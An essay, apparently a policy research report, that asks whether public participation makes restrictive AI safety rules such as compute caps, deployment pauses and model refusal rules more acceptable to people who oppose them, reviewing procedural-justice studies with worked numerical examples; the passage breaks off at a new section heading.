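# Does Public Participation Make Restrictive AI Safety Rules More Acceptable?

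## What the claim says, and what counts as a restrictive AI rule

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. People tend to react better to a decision when they think the process was fair, a tendency researchers call the fair process effect. It interests governments because it seems to make decisions more acceptable even to people who opposed them. For example, a driver who opposed a new road charge may put up with it more readily after a fair hearing.

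AI safety policies also leave some people on the losing side. A government may cap the computing power that AI companies can use, or a company may hold back a finished model or train it to refuse certain requests. The claim is that the fair process effect applies to restrictive rules like these, so people who dislike a rule will accept it more readily if the public helped make it.

The claim involves two causal steps. The way an authority makes a decision, say after a public consultation, affects how fair people think the process was, and that judgement affects how willing they are to accept the result. Both steps have to hold, and a weak effect at either one reduces the overall effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consultation raises people's rating of the process by half a point on a seven-point scale, and that each extra point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 points.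 The consultation then raises acceptance by only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points.

People's prior preferences complicate this. Outcome favourability is how closely a decision matches what a person wanted, whatever their reason. The reason may be unselfish, as when someone opposes a pause in AI development because they think it will delay medicines for other people. A decision loser is a person who wanted a different outcome from the one the authority chose. Losing can affect the chain in two places, by leading people to call the process unfair and by leading them to reject the result whatever they think of the process.

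### Three kinds of restriction

A restrictive AI rule is a safety measure that forbids, caps or delays something developers or users could otherwise do with AI. Much AI safety policy falls outside this definition. For example, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Such duties take money and staff time, but they do not in themselves stop developers or users from doing anything they could do before.

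A compute limit is a cap or threshold on the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, or on building the facilities that supply it. New York has the nearest current example. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that halts new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts of electricity, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Under the order, the state stops issuing environmental permits for up to a year while officials write new standards, according to the governor's press release in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

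New York is an imperfect example. Its order limits compute, but it isn't an AI safety rule, because Hochul's stated reasons were utility bills, natural resources and the power grid. If residents welcome the order because they want lower electricity bills, we still know little about how they would react to a limit meant to keep AI under human control. For limits with that purpose, we have to look at proposals. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power and to move much of it away from research that makes models more capable. Only the second measure is a restriction. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

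The two limits would hurt different people. New York's order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), and the burden falls first on developers and their investors. Local communities are split. Backers of data centres say that such bans mean fewer jobs for towns, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), and Maine's governor vetoed a similar moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that was struggling after its mill closed. Neighbours who worry about water and electricity prices may welcome the ban. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, ordinary customers might even gain for a while. In their worked example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for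 capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%.

A deployment pause is a temporary halt to training, releasing or using an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took several such steps in late 2026. It delayed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their day. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic imposed these delays on itself, so the public had no part in them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation, but he rejects a general stop as infeasible and undesirable.

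A pause makes users wait, and investors lose money if a rival gets ahead. Amodei had recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times took the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Patients may have the most to lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, a long enough pause would lead to similar deaths. The patients affected are hard to study because nobody can identify today whom an earlier cure would save, and a survey of decision losers will mostly reach people who know what they are losing.

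A model behaviour restriction is a rule about what an AI model must not do for its users, such as help them build a biological weapon. Companies write most of these rules themselves. Anthropic steers its models with a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, and other developers have their own guardrails. The rules burden users whose purposes are harmless but whose requests resemble dangerous ones, such as a biologist who studies the same pathogens that a terrorist might want. Developers can lose those users to a less strict competitor.

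### Four meanings of "acceptable"

Marta, an invented person, tests companies' computer networks by attacking them with the owners' permission. She has been using an AI model to write the attack code. A new rule requires AI models to refuse to write it, and Marta thinks the rule is a mistake.

A person can dislike a restrictive AI rule and still accept it. A poll on support for AI regulation would record her as an opponent, but she might tell an interviewer that she is willing to live by the rule, and stop lobbying her member of parliament. The claim about participation concerns decision acceptance, which is a stated willingness to accept and comply with a decision.

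Compliance is what Marta actually does, and it can differ from acceptance. If every model she can get refuses her requests, she complies whatever she thinks of the rule. Low rates of rule-breaking are therefore poor evidence of acceptance where a restriction enforces itself. She might also sincerely accept the rule and then, with a deadline close, break it by downloading a model that she can run on her own machine with the safeguards removed.

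Perceived legitimacy is the belief that whoever made a rule had the right to make it and did so properly. Marta may think a rule foolish and still accept that parliament had the right to pass it. She may also adapt to a rule that a company wrote alone, while still thinking that nobody authorised the company to decide how her profession works.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri applies this last idea to AI. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. On this view, the maker of a perfectly behaved model could still lack legitimacy. Abiri's precedent is social media, which gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the terms. Better company procedures address only part of that complaint. Meta, the owner of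 Facebook, created an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can justify how a company applies its rules but cannot explain why the company should hold the power at all.

As a remedy, Abiri proposes public authorship, in which institutions that people already recognise as speaking for them adopt the important rules for AI, publish the reasons and revise the rules in public. Abiri also calls for rules that ordinary people can understand and a real chance to challenge decisions afterwards, so participation is only part of the programme.

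The argument is theoretical, and its evidence comes mostly from outside AI. The closest finding Abiri cites is from a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang. Putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. So the form of a decision can make a restriction seem more legitimate, at least for speech rules in an authoritarian state. Abiri's suggestion that resistance to AI rules shows a lack of authorisation is less clear. Marta may resist because she has lost a useful tool, and she would still be without it if the public had written the rule.

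### Forms of participation

Participation covers very different arrangements, and two features separate them: who takes part, and how much power they have over the result.

| Form | Who takes part | Power over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Anyone who chooses to write in, often organised groups and people with strong views | Advisory: officials read the replies and then decide |
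| Survey input | A sample of people, often one that mirrors the population | Advisory: the answers are one input among several |
| Mini-public | A group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations | Usually advisory, sometimes with a promise of a formal response |
| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | Often binding, though some are advisory |

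All four give people voice, the chance to express their views before a decision, but they spread it unevenly. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, but one with 100 members in a country of ten million still leaves out 99.999% of the population. The wider public is everyone who lives under a decision but did not take part in the mini-public or consultation, and it almost certainly includes Marta. An assembly can affect her only if she hears about it and thinks that people like her had a fair chance to be there.

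The public's power over a decision can vary even within one form of participation. A recommendation is honoured if the final decision follows it. Participation is tokenistic if it has no real chance of changing the decision, however many people it involves. A government can ignore an excellent assembly on AI, or rewrite a bill because of a modest consultation. Abiri sets three conditions for distinguishing credible public authorship from ceremony: the participants must credibly represent the public, the materials and proceedings must be open to review, and the institution that receives the recommendations must either adopt them or justify departing from them. The last condition is weaker than a binding vote, because an authority could meet it while rejecting every recommendation, as long as it gave its reasons.

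### What a fair test needs

The claim is about decision losers, so researchers testing it have to identify the losers and analyze their responses separately. They need to ask people what they want before the decision is announced, because people may later change what they say they wanted. Losers can include people who wanted stricter rules as well as people who wanted looser ones. For example, someone who wanted a total ban on some use of AI loses when the government settles for a mild limit.

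Average acceptance can be higher in one city than in another only because more people there already wanted the rule. In an invented example, a citizens' assembly writes an AI rule in one city, and officials write the same rule by themselves in another. In both cities, supporters' acceptance of the rule averages 6.4 on a seven-point scale and opponents' averages 2.4. Supporters make up 70% of the first city and 50% of the second, so average acceptance is 0.7 × 6.4 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 5.2 in the first and 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 4.4 in the second. The average is higher in the city with the assembly, but the assembly did not make opponents more accepting of the rule.

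A test also needs a comparison process, meaning the same rule made in another way. The rule has to be the same because participation often changes what gets decided. If an assembly softens a rule and opponents then mind it less, they are responding to an outcome they prefer, and the process may have had no effect of its own. An experiment can avoid this problem by describing one rule to everybody and randomly varying only the account of who made it. But this is less realistic, since reading a paragraph about an assembly is very different from living under its decision. Real assemblies lack a comparison, because each happens once, in one place, and nobody sees what the same public would have thought of the same rule without it.

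The third requirement is a measure of acceptance. A direct one is to ask people how willing they are to accept and comply with the decision. Asking whether they support the rule measures whether they like it, and asking whether they trust the government measures something broader than the rule or the process. It also helps to ask whether they think the process was fair. If participation doesn't increase acceptance, this can show whether it failed to make the process seem fairer, or whether it did but people still didn't accept the decision. People on the losing side who call the process unfair also tend to reject its result, but losing could have caused both answers, regardless of the process.

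## Why having a say can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept

Psychologists who study the fair process effect disagree about why having a say makes people more willing to accept a decision. It may give them a chance of a better result, show that the authority respects them, or give them a clue about whether to trust a decision they can't judge themselves. Each explanation implies a different answer to who would accept an AI restriction, and after what kind of consultation.

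### Control, respect and rules of thumb

The oldest explanation comes from research on disputes settled by a third party, such as a judge. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who published *Procedural Justice* in 1975, distinguished control over the decision from control over the process. People who go to court let a judge decide, but they keep some control over the process because they choose which arguments and evidence the judge hears. Thibaut and Walker thought people value this control mainly because it may improve the result. *Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) reports that in early experiments on such disputes, people's satisfaction depended on how far the procedure let them present all the relevant information to the decision maker.

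On this account, having a say helps only if it could change the outcome. Marta, the security tester whose AI model may no longer write attack code, would value a consultation that might lead to an exemption for licensed professionals like her, but she would have no reason to value one that opened after the rule was final. Consulting other people would also do little for her unless they wanted what she wants.

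E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, the relational model. People want to belong to groups and have good standing in them, and they judge their standing by how an authority treats them. An official who listens to Marta shows that she counts as a member of the community, even if the official then decides against her. So having a say should help even when it can't affect the result, and it should help most when the person cares about the group the authority represents. *Morality and Justice* (Skitka, Bauman and Mullen, 2016) reviews evidence that fits this model. People give more weight to procedures and treatment, relative to material outcomes, when they have low status or a strong need for social identity.

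Lind later worked with Kees van den Bos and others on fairness heuristic theory. Anyone who defers to an authority risks exploitation, and usually can't check whether the authority is honest or the decision is good. But people can often see how the authority made the decision, and they use that as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, in place of the information they lack. Process should therefore matter most when people can't judge the outcome or the authority, and less once they have better information about either.

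These explanations can all be true at once. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) treat fairness heuristic theory as explaining how people judge fairness, and the control and relational models as explaining why they care about it. Marta could hope that a consultation will get her an exemption, feel respected because officials asked her, and take being asked as a sign that they are honest.

### Voice after the decision

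Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) designed an experiment to separate the effect of control from that of respect. Some participants gave their opinion before an authority made its decision, others gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer influence the decision, and a third group had no say. If people value having a say only because it can get them a better result, those who spoke afterwards should have rated the procedure no fairer than those who never spoke.

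Participants who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no voice. Control over the decision is hard to use as an explanation for why speaking afterwards raised ratings, but the higher ratings from those who spoke beforehand suggest that the chance of influence matters too. For illustration, suppose the average ratings were 5.0, 4.4 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Speaking before the decision would then raise perceived fairness by 1.4 points compared with having no voice. Of that increase, 4.4 − 3.6 = 0.8 points would have nothing to do with influence. At most 5.0 − 4.4 = 0.6 points would come from the chance of influence, and perhaps less, because asking people early may also seem more respectful than asking them late.

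The experiment supports Lind and Tyler's view that voice is more than a tool for getting one's way. But the finding concerns fairness ratings, which are only the first step in the causal chain. The participants also spoke for themselves, which few people would do in a public decision about AI. And the finding doesn't justify inviting comments on a decision the government has secretly already made, because people who find out may end up more frustrated than if nobody had asked them.

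### Who is listening

If having a say works by showing people respect, it should matter less when the authority is from outside their group. Several studies had found this pattern, but Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, suspected it arose instead because people tend to expect an outside authority to favour its own group, and being heard is worth little if the listener is biased.

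In one experiment, 128 students at the University of Skövde in Sweden imagined competing for a promotion against a colleague from another department. A manager from the colleague's department would choose between them. The researchers randomly varied whether the manager had a reputation for favouring that department, whether the candidates could argue their case, and who got the job. The chance to argue their case affected the students' willingness to accept the decision only when the manager had a reputation for being unbiased. A second experiment found the same pattern in people's intentions to protest.

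The manager was an outsider in every version, so voice can matter even when the decision-maker is an outsider. This is mildly encouraging for AI rules, because a company's users are not members of the company, and its consultation might still matter to them if they think it will weigh their views honestly. But an AI company has an obvious interest in the result, and users who expect bias may discount the consultation. The same could happen when a government consults people who voted against it.

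The result only partly fits fairness heuristic theory. If people use process as a substitute for knowing whether an authority is trustworthy, they should rely on process less when they already know the authority's reputation, whether good or bad. But voice became irrelevant only when the reputation was bad.

### Consulting someone else

Most people who live under an AI rule will have had no personal say in it. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) studied people in that position, using decisions about carbon capture and storage, which stores carbon dioxide underground instead of releasing it into the air. In three experiments, students at Leiden University in the Netherlands read about a board advising the national government on whether to use the technology. The researchers varied whom the board had consulted and asked the students how far they would accept its advice.

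| Experiment | Whom the board heard | Acceptance of its advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (40 students) | Environmental groups and industry | 5.62 |
| | Neither | 4.61 |
| 2 (80 students) | Environmental groups and industry | 5.54 |
| | Environmental groups only | 4.59 |
| | Industry only | 4.54 |
| 3 (83 students), informed about the technology | Both groups and a sample of the public | 5.67 |
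| | Both groups only | 4.68 |
| 3, not informed | Both groups and a sample of the public | 5.25 |
| | Both groups only | 5.20 |

Nobody had consulted the students themselves. In the third experiment, those who read about the public sample were also told they were not in it, which is roughly the wider public's position when a mini-public meets. Consulting the sample still raised acceptance by about a point among students who had read an explanation of the technology.

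Terwel attributes this effect to trust. People who can't assess a complex policy consider whether the decision maker is trustworthy, and they take a fair hearing for the interested groups as evidence that it is. Personal control and personal respect don't explain the effect well, since the students had no influence over the board and no dealings with it. In the first experiment, the students rated the board's trustworthiness before they learned what it had advised. The average rating was 4.71 when the board had heard both groups and 3.82 when it had heard neither.

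A statistical analysis suggests that trust may explain part of the procedure's effect on acceptance. In the first experiment, the standardised effect was 0.39, and it fell to 0.22 once the analysis took trust into account, so trust would explain about 44% of the effect ((0.39 − 0.22) / 0.39). In the second experiment, the effect fell from 0.36 to 0.28, a share of about 22%. These shares are rough because the researchers varied the procedure but only measured trust, and something else about a fair procedure could have raised both trust and acceptance.

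In the second experiment, hearing only environmental groups did no better than hearing only industry, even though Dutch people tend to trust environmental groups more on this technology. If the finding carries over to AI, a board that consulted only safety campaigners would gain as little as one that consulted only AI companies.

These experiments provide little evidence about how people react to decisions they oppose. In the first, the board gave some students advice in favor of the technology and others advice against it, and taking the students' own views into account didn't change the pattern. But with 40 students across four conditions, few could have received advice they firmly opposed, and Terwel notes that the students had no particularly strong feelings about the outcome. In the third experiment, the students said how willing they were to accept the board's advice without learning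 what it was, so none of them were reacting to advice they opposed.

### Evidence from police, courts and governments

The evidence for these theories extends well beyond these experiments, and most of it comes from criminal justice. In Tyler's model of regulation, as *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice* describes it, people who see a process as fair come to accept authorities over the long term and cooperate with them. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support parts of this model. According to the summary in *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024), people who rate police officers and judges as fairer also see their actions as more legitimate, agree more with their decisions and are more willing to work with them later.

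In criminal justice research, procedural justice is associated with legitimacy, and legitimacy with compliance, including in studies that follow people over time. The direct link between procedural justice and compliance is fairly weak and does not appear reliably in those studies. If fair treatment makes people obey the law, it seems to do so mostly by persuading them that the authority is legitimate.

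Gulevich and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of research on politics, which is closer to AI regulation. Across 69 samples with 50,814 respondents, people who thought political procedures were fairer had more positive attitudes to politicians, institutions and the political system. This held in both democracies and authoritarian states. But the link was weaker for attitudes to particular procedures and decisions than for attitudes to institutions and the system as a whole. This weakens the case for the claim about AI rules, which concerns acceptance of a particular decision. A fair process might improve Marta's opinion of parliament without making her any happier to live under its ban. The results also varied widely between studies, and the differences the researchers examined explained only 43% of the variation.

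Two omissions limit what the analysis can show about participation. It leaves out studies that asked about only one element of fairness, and voice is one of four in Tyler's account, alongside neutrality, respect and trustworthiness. A consultation supplies voice but may do nothing for the other three. The analysis also leaves out private companies, which write most model behaviour restrictions.

Most of this research is correlational, which is the main objection to it. Researchers ask people how fair a process was and how they feel about the authority or the decision, and compare the answers. An unwelcome outcome can make both answers more negative. A driver who gets a fine may call the officer unfair and also resent the law, however well the officer behaved. General trust in government could produce the same link by making both answers more favourable.

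Experiments that vary the actual procedure avoid this problem, but few measure acceptance. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those focused on acceptance of the decision. The paper's own experiments on policy decisions found that getting the preferred outcome mattered far more than the procedure.

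Police programmes designed to treat people more fairly have improved compliance and cooperation, so the link between fair treatment and compliance is not found only in surveys. But the programmes did not improve legitimacy, which is supposed to explain that link. An encounter with a police officer is also personal, which makes it much closer to the relational model than a national rule on what AI models may do.

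### People who are sure they are right

Some people care so much about the result that the process may hardly matter to them. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the belief that one's view on an issue reflects fundamental right and wrong. Moral conviction depends on a person's attitude rather than the issue. Two people can oppose the same law equally strongly, one because it is inconvenient and the other because they think it is evil.

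*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes research on a 2006 US Supreme Court decision that let states decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's moral conviction about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether they accepted the decision than their view of the Court's fairness and legitimacy, which had been measured before the ruling. Opponents with strong moral convictions saw the decision as unfair and not binding, regardless of how legitimate they had thought the Court was. A later study of the Court's decision on same-sex marriage replicated the result.

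In one experiment, participants either had or did not have a say in how a group divided a donation to a charity whose aims either agreed or conflicted with their views on abortion. Participants thought it was fairer to have a say. But among those with strong moral convictions about abortion, only the charity's aims affected whether they thought the decision was fair.

In another experiment, people judged the fairness of a criminal defendant's death. He had been either killed by vigilantes or executed after a fair trial. Participants who were sure he was guilty found his death equally fair either way, and those who were sure he was innocent found it equally unfair. The trial affected how fair the death seemed only to participants who didn't know whether he was guilty.

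Skitka, Bauman and Mullen explain this much as fairness heuristic theory would. When people can't tell whether an authority has decided correctly, they rely on its legitimacy instead. People with moral certainty don't need to, because they think they already know the right answer. They can judge the authority by whether it reached that answer, and they take a decision they consider wrong as evidence that the system is broken.

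Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler questioned whether moral convictions override procedural fairness in this way, and the dispute was partly about how to analyse the data. Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* that when people had strong convictions, their view of the process before a decision had little or no effect on whether they accepted it. But Skitka and Mullen conceded that people who thought the process fair beforehand sometimes still thought so afterwards, even when they had a moral stake in the result. Such people can still consider the process fair but reject its result, in which case the first step in the chain holds and the second fails.

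Skitka and Mullen's evidence is the better guide to what a fair process achieves, because it relies on answers people gave before the decision, which winning or losing could not influence. It is still not conclusive. The Supreme Court studies measured acceptance but did not vary the Court's procedures. The charity and vigilante experiments did vary the procedure, but they measured whether people thought the outcome was fair, and a person might accept an outcome they think is unfair.

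### When nobody can see the benefit

A driver who opposed a road charge can see after a year whether traffic has improved, but someone who opposed a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe can't check its effect this way. If no catastrophe happens, they can't tell whether the rule prevented one, because there might not have been one without the rule either.

People would learn little from experience about whether a safety rule works, as an invented example shows. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a certain compute limit, and that the limit either halves the risk or does nothing. Someone starts out thinking each possibility is 50% likely. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1%, if the limit works, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, if it doesn't. After ten years without a catastrophe, the person should think it 95.1 / (95.1 + 90.4), or about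 51%, likely that the limit works, up from 50%. The drawbacks of restrictive rules, meanwhile, are easy to see, at least for someone like Marta who runs into a refusal every week.

None of these theories was developed for AI, so applying them here involves inference. On Thibaut and Walker's account, people value a say because it might influence the decision, so it makes no difference that the rules' benefit is hidden. People would value a say over the visible burdens, such as who gets an exemption or how long a pause lasts. They would care less about a consultation if experts had already decided everything that mattered. Participation would also do little to make the rules more acceptable to the wider public, who took no part and won no concessions.

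The hidden benefit also has no special role in the relational model. Acceptance depends on whether people identify with whoever makes the rule, so they should accept a restriction more readily from a national parliament than from a foreign company. The model offers some hope for emergencies, when a government has to halt a dangerous AI system overnight and can't consult anyone first. The experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley suggests that hearing people afterwards would still make the process seem fairer.

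Fairness heuristic theory gives the most optimistic prediction. If people rely on process when they can't judge the outcome, they should rely on it heavily for a rule whose benefit stays hidden, and continue to for years because no later evidence replaces it. By the same logic, a bad process would do unusual damage. But in Terwel's third experiment, the procedure made no difference to the students who knew least about carbon capture, though the theory implies they should have depended on it most. Terwel's explanation is that people have to know something about an issue before they see why anyone should be consulted. Many people may know too little about catastrophic AI risk for a citizens' assembly on it to impress them.

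According to research on moral conviction, people can be certain about a rule even when they can't see its benefit. Someone convinced that a pause in AI development will let patients die, and that this is wrong, doesn't need to rely on the fairness of the process to judge the pause. The same is true of someone who thinks that building superhuman AI is wrong in itself and that a mild compute limit is a betrayal. Neither gets what they want if a government adopts a moderate rule, and a fair process would probably not lead either of them to accept it. A fair process is more likely to work with people who dislike the rule but are unsure whether the danger is real, provided they know enough about the issue to care how the government decided.

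## How much procedure matters when the decision is a public policy

Suppose the ban on AI-written attack code allows exemptions for licensed professionals, and Marta applies for one. An official reads her application, asks about her clients and decides. The official's decision is a ruling on one person's case, whereas the ban is a policy that binds everyone. The psychologists Leung, Tong and Lind pointed out that most research on procedural justice concerns rulings. Esaiasson and colleagues build on this point, using a refused building permit as an example of a ruling and a tax rise as an example of a policy.

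Procedure could easily matter less for policies than for decisions about individuals. Marta knows facts about her work that nobody else knows, and telling the official about them may settle her case, but her opinion of the ban is one among millions. She can judge from the official's questions whether anyone took her seriously, but she has no similar contact with the members of parliament who passed the ban, and they have never heard of her. Governments also have few ways to make a policy. They can leave it to elected representatives, expert administrators, judges or the voters in a referendum. They can add hearings or a citizens' assembly, but they can't give every citizen the attention Marta gets from the official.

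Compute limits, deployment pauses and restrictions on model behaviour are public policies, so studies of policy decisions are a better guide to them than evidence from police encounters and courtrooms. But these studies come from other fields, such as school rules, wind farms and road traffic, and apply to AI only by analogy.

### Two ways the outcome affects acceptance

In the familiar model, the procedure used to make a decision affects how fair people think the process is, which in turn affects whether they accept the result. Esaiasson and colleagues add that winning or losing can affect both perceived fairness and acceptance. They estimated all of these effects together in 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students.

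Eighteen of the experiments used vignettes, which are short descriptions of an imaginary decision. In most of them, a municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from its schools. Participants gave their own view, then read what the municipality had decided and who had made the decision, for example local politicians, expert administrators or citizens in a referendum.

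The other nine experiments used real money. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each, which they could donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The classes usually discussed the choice for about 20 minutes first, and each then decided by a procedure the researchers had assigned at random.

Participants in every experiment rated how fair the process was and how willing they were "to accept and comply with the decision", both on seven-point scales.

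### A worked example

In experiment 1, Esaiasson and colleagues approached adults travelling through Gothenburg's central station. The 312 people in the analysis read that either a local referendum or expert administrators had decided whether to ban religious symbols. Effects are reported on a scale from 0 to 1, so multiplying them by 6 converts them to points on the seven-point scale, which runs from 1 to 7.

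| Effect in experiment 1 | On the 0 to 1 scale | In points on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts, on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 1.7 |
| Getting one's way, on perceived fairness | 0.196 | 1.2 |
| Referendum instead of experts, on acceptance (total) | 0.097 | 0.6 |
| Getting one's way, on acceptance (total) | 0.397 | 2.4 |

The referendum made the process seem 1.7 points fairer, which is 0.285 on the model's scale. Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.378 points more acceptance, so the referendum's effect through fairness was 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108. Its effect on acceptance apart from perceived fairness was −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero. The total effect was 0.097, or about 0.6 points.

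Getting the decision they wanted raised people's acceptance by 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074 through perceived fairness and by 0.323 directly. The total of 0.397, or 2.4 points, is four times the referendum's effect of 0.6 points. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that procedure affected winners' and losers' acceptance differently, so we can add the two effects. Someone who lost in a referendum would still be about 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 points less accepting than someone who won when experts decided.

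These participants did care about procedure, since the referendum raised their fairness ratings more than winning did. But less than two fifths of that gain carried over to acceptance, and winning also had a large direct effect on acceptance.

The link between fairness and acceptance may be even weaker than the estimated 0.378, because resentment of a decision can lower both ratings. This problem doesn't affect the referendum's total effect of 0.097, since the procedure was assigned at random.

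### How typical the example is

The total effect of procedure on acceptance in Experiment 1 was the fifth largest of the 27. The median procedure effect was 0.039, or about 0.2 points, and only seven of the effects were statistically significant. The median effect of getting one's way was 0.344, or about 2.1 points. That is almost nine times as large, although Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice as strong as the procedure's.

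Experiment 1 also tested an unusually large change in procedure. Few governments could hold a referendum on every controversial rule, and smaller changes usually did less for acceptance. In the experiment most like a public consultation, experts decided how to use a class's money, and only some classes could discuss the options first. Discussion raised perceived fairness by one point but acceptance by only 0.09 points. With 118 students, the experiment could have missed an effect of half a point. In two other experiments, choosing representatives by lottery rather than election made no significant difference to acceptance. This is relevant to mini-publics, which usually choose their members by lottery.

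Open bias had a larger effect. In classes where the experimenter forced a second vote to help the option that had lost the first, acceptance was 0.8 points lower than in classes where the experimenter didn't interfere. If a government already follows decent procedures, rigging them may therefore reduce acceptance more than improving them would increase it.

Most of the participants were teenagers, and few had a stake in the imaginary decisions. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment with 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited survey panel, on whether a municipality should ban begging, a major political controversy in Sweden at the time. A referendum raised acceptance by 0.024 (0.14 points) compared with a decision by the local council, and the difference was not statistically significant. Getting the decision they wanted raised participants' acceptance by 0.416 (2.5 points).

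Two survey experiments with the general population in Norway had similar results. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen (2017) found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while influence over the decision generally made no difference. Arnesen concludes that citizens prefer a "stealth democracy", in which they are involved as little as possible. The results don't require that conclusion. People can want a say and think a process fairer for including one, as many of the Swedish participants did, without becoming much more willing to accept a decision they dislike.

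### Participation compared with ordinary politics

Werner and Marien (2020) argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* that researchers should compare participation with the way governments usually make decisions, through elected representatives. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, this is because participatory procedures don't need to be perfect, only better than the current ones. Researchers should therefore look at how people who don't get the decision they wanted respond under each procedure.

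Werner and Marien analysed 12 experiments with 5,352 participants. Nine reuse the Swedish data. The other three took place in the Netherlands, where participants watched a short cartoon about a decision in their municipality. In one experiment, the decision was whether to open a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees. In the other two, it was whether police or social workers should get more money or smaller cuts. The cartoon showed either the mayor and councillors making the decision, or the municipality following the majority view of a forum of 40 residents chosen by lot.

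In all 12 experiments, people thought the participatory process was fairer, even when they disliked the outcome. According to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, participation raised perceived fairness by 0.07 to 0.27 on the 0 to 1 scale, and winning raised it by 0.04 to 0.38. The median effects were about 0.19 and 0.22, so participation affected perceived fairness nearly as much as winning did. In the experiment on the refugee centre, the forum raised perceived fairness by about half a point on the seven-point scale, as much for losers as for winners.

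Some of these figures probably overstate the gain over ordinary politics, because the Swedish comparisons seem to include decisions by experts as well as politicians. For example, Werner and Marien estimate the gain in fairness among the Gothenburg travellers at 0.19. Esaiasson and colleagues found a gain of 0.285 when they compared a referendum with decisions by experts, but only 0.093 compared with decisions by elected politicians.

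The two teams' conclusions are compatible. Esaiasson and colleagues compare the effects of procedure and outcome on acceptance, while Werner and Marien compare the effects of different procedures on perceived fairness. Both conclusions hold in the begging experiment, which both teams analysed. Losers rated the process 0.20, or 1.2 points, fairer after a referendum than after a council decision, but the referendum barely changed acceptance in the sample as a whole.

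In the full sample, the link between fairness and acceptance was 0.467, and the referendum had a small direct effect of −0.034 on acceptance. If both figures also hold for losers, the referendum raised their acceptance by roughly 0.20 × 0.467 − 0.034 = 0.06, or a little under 0.4 points.

Werner and Marien's comparison is more useful to a government that has already settled on an AI restriction. It can't give opponents what they want without dropping the rule, but it can choose how to adopt it, so it needs to know how much more acceptance participation would bring than ordinary legislation. Eight of the Swedish experiments, including the one on begging, compared a direct vote with a decision by elected representatives. The median gain in acceptance from a direct vote was about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, while the median effect of getting one's way was about 2 points. A direct vote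 would therefore make up about a fifth of the difference between losing and winning.

Werner's doctoral thesis, *Pragmatic citizens*, describes the effects of participation on perceived legitimacy as positive but small. They may be larger for people who distrust politicians. For *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,083 adults in South Korea about plans to build a park and merge local schools. Both supporters and opponents of the plans saw the process as more legitimate if the local government had consulted a citizens' forum. The forum made a bigger difference to people with strong anti-elite attitudes and very little difference to those with weak ones. If AI rules follow the same pattern, participation would help most with people who think that politicians and technology companies arrange the rules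 between themselves. But the Korean survey measured opinions of the process, not willingness to accept the plans.

### Fairness judgements before and after the result

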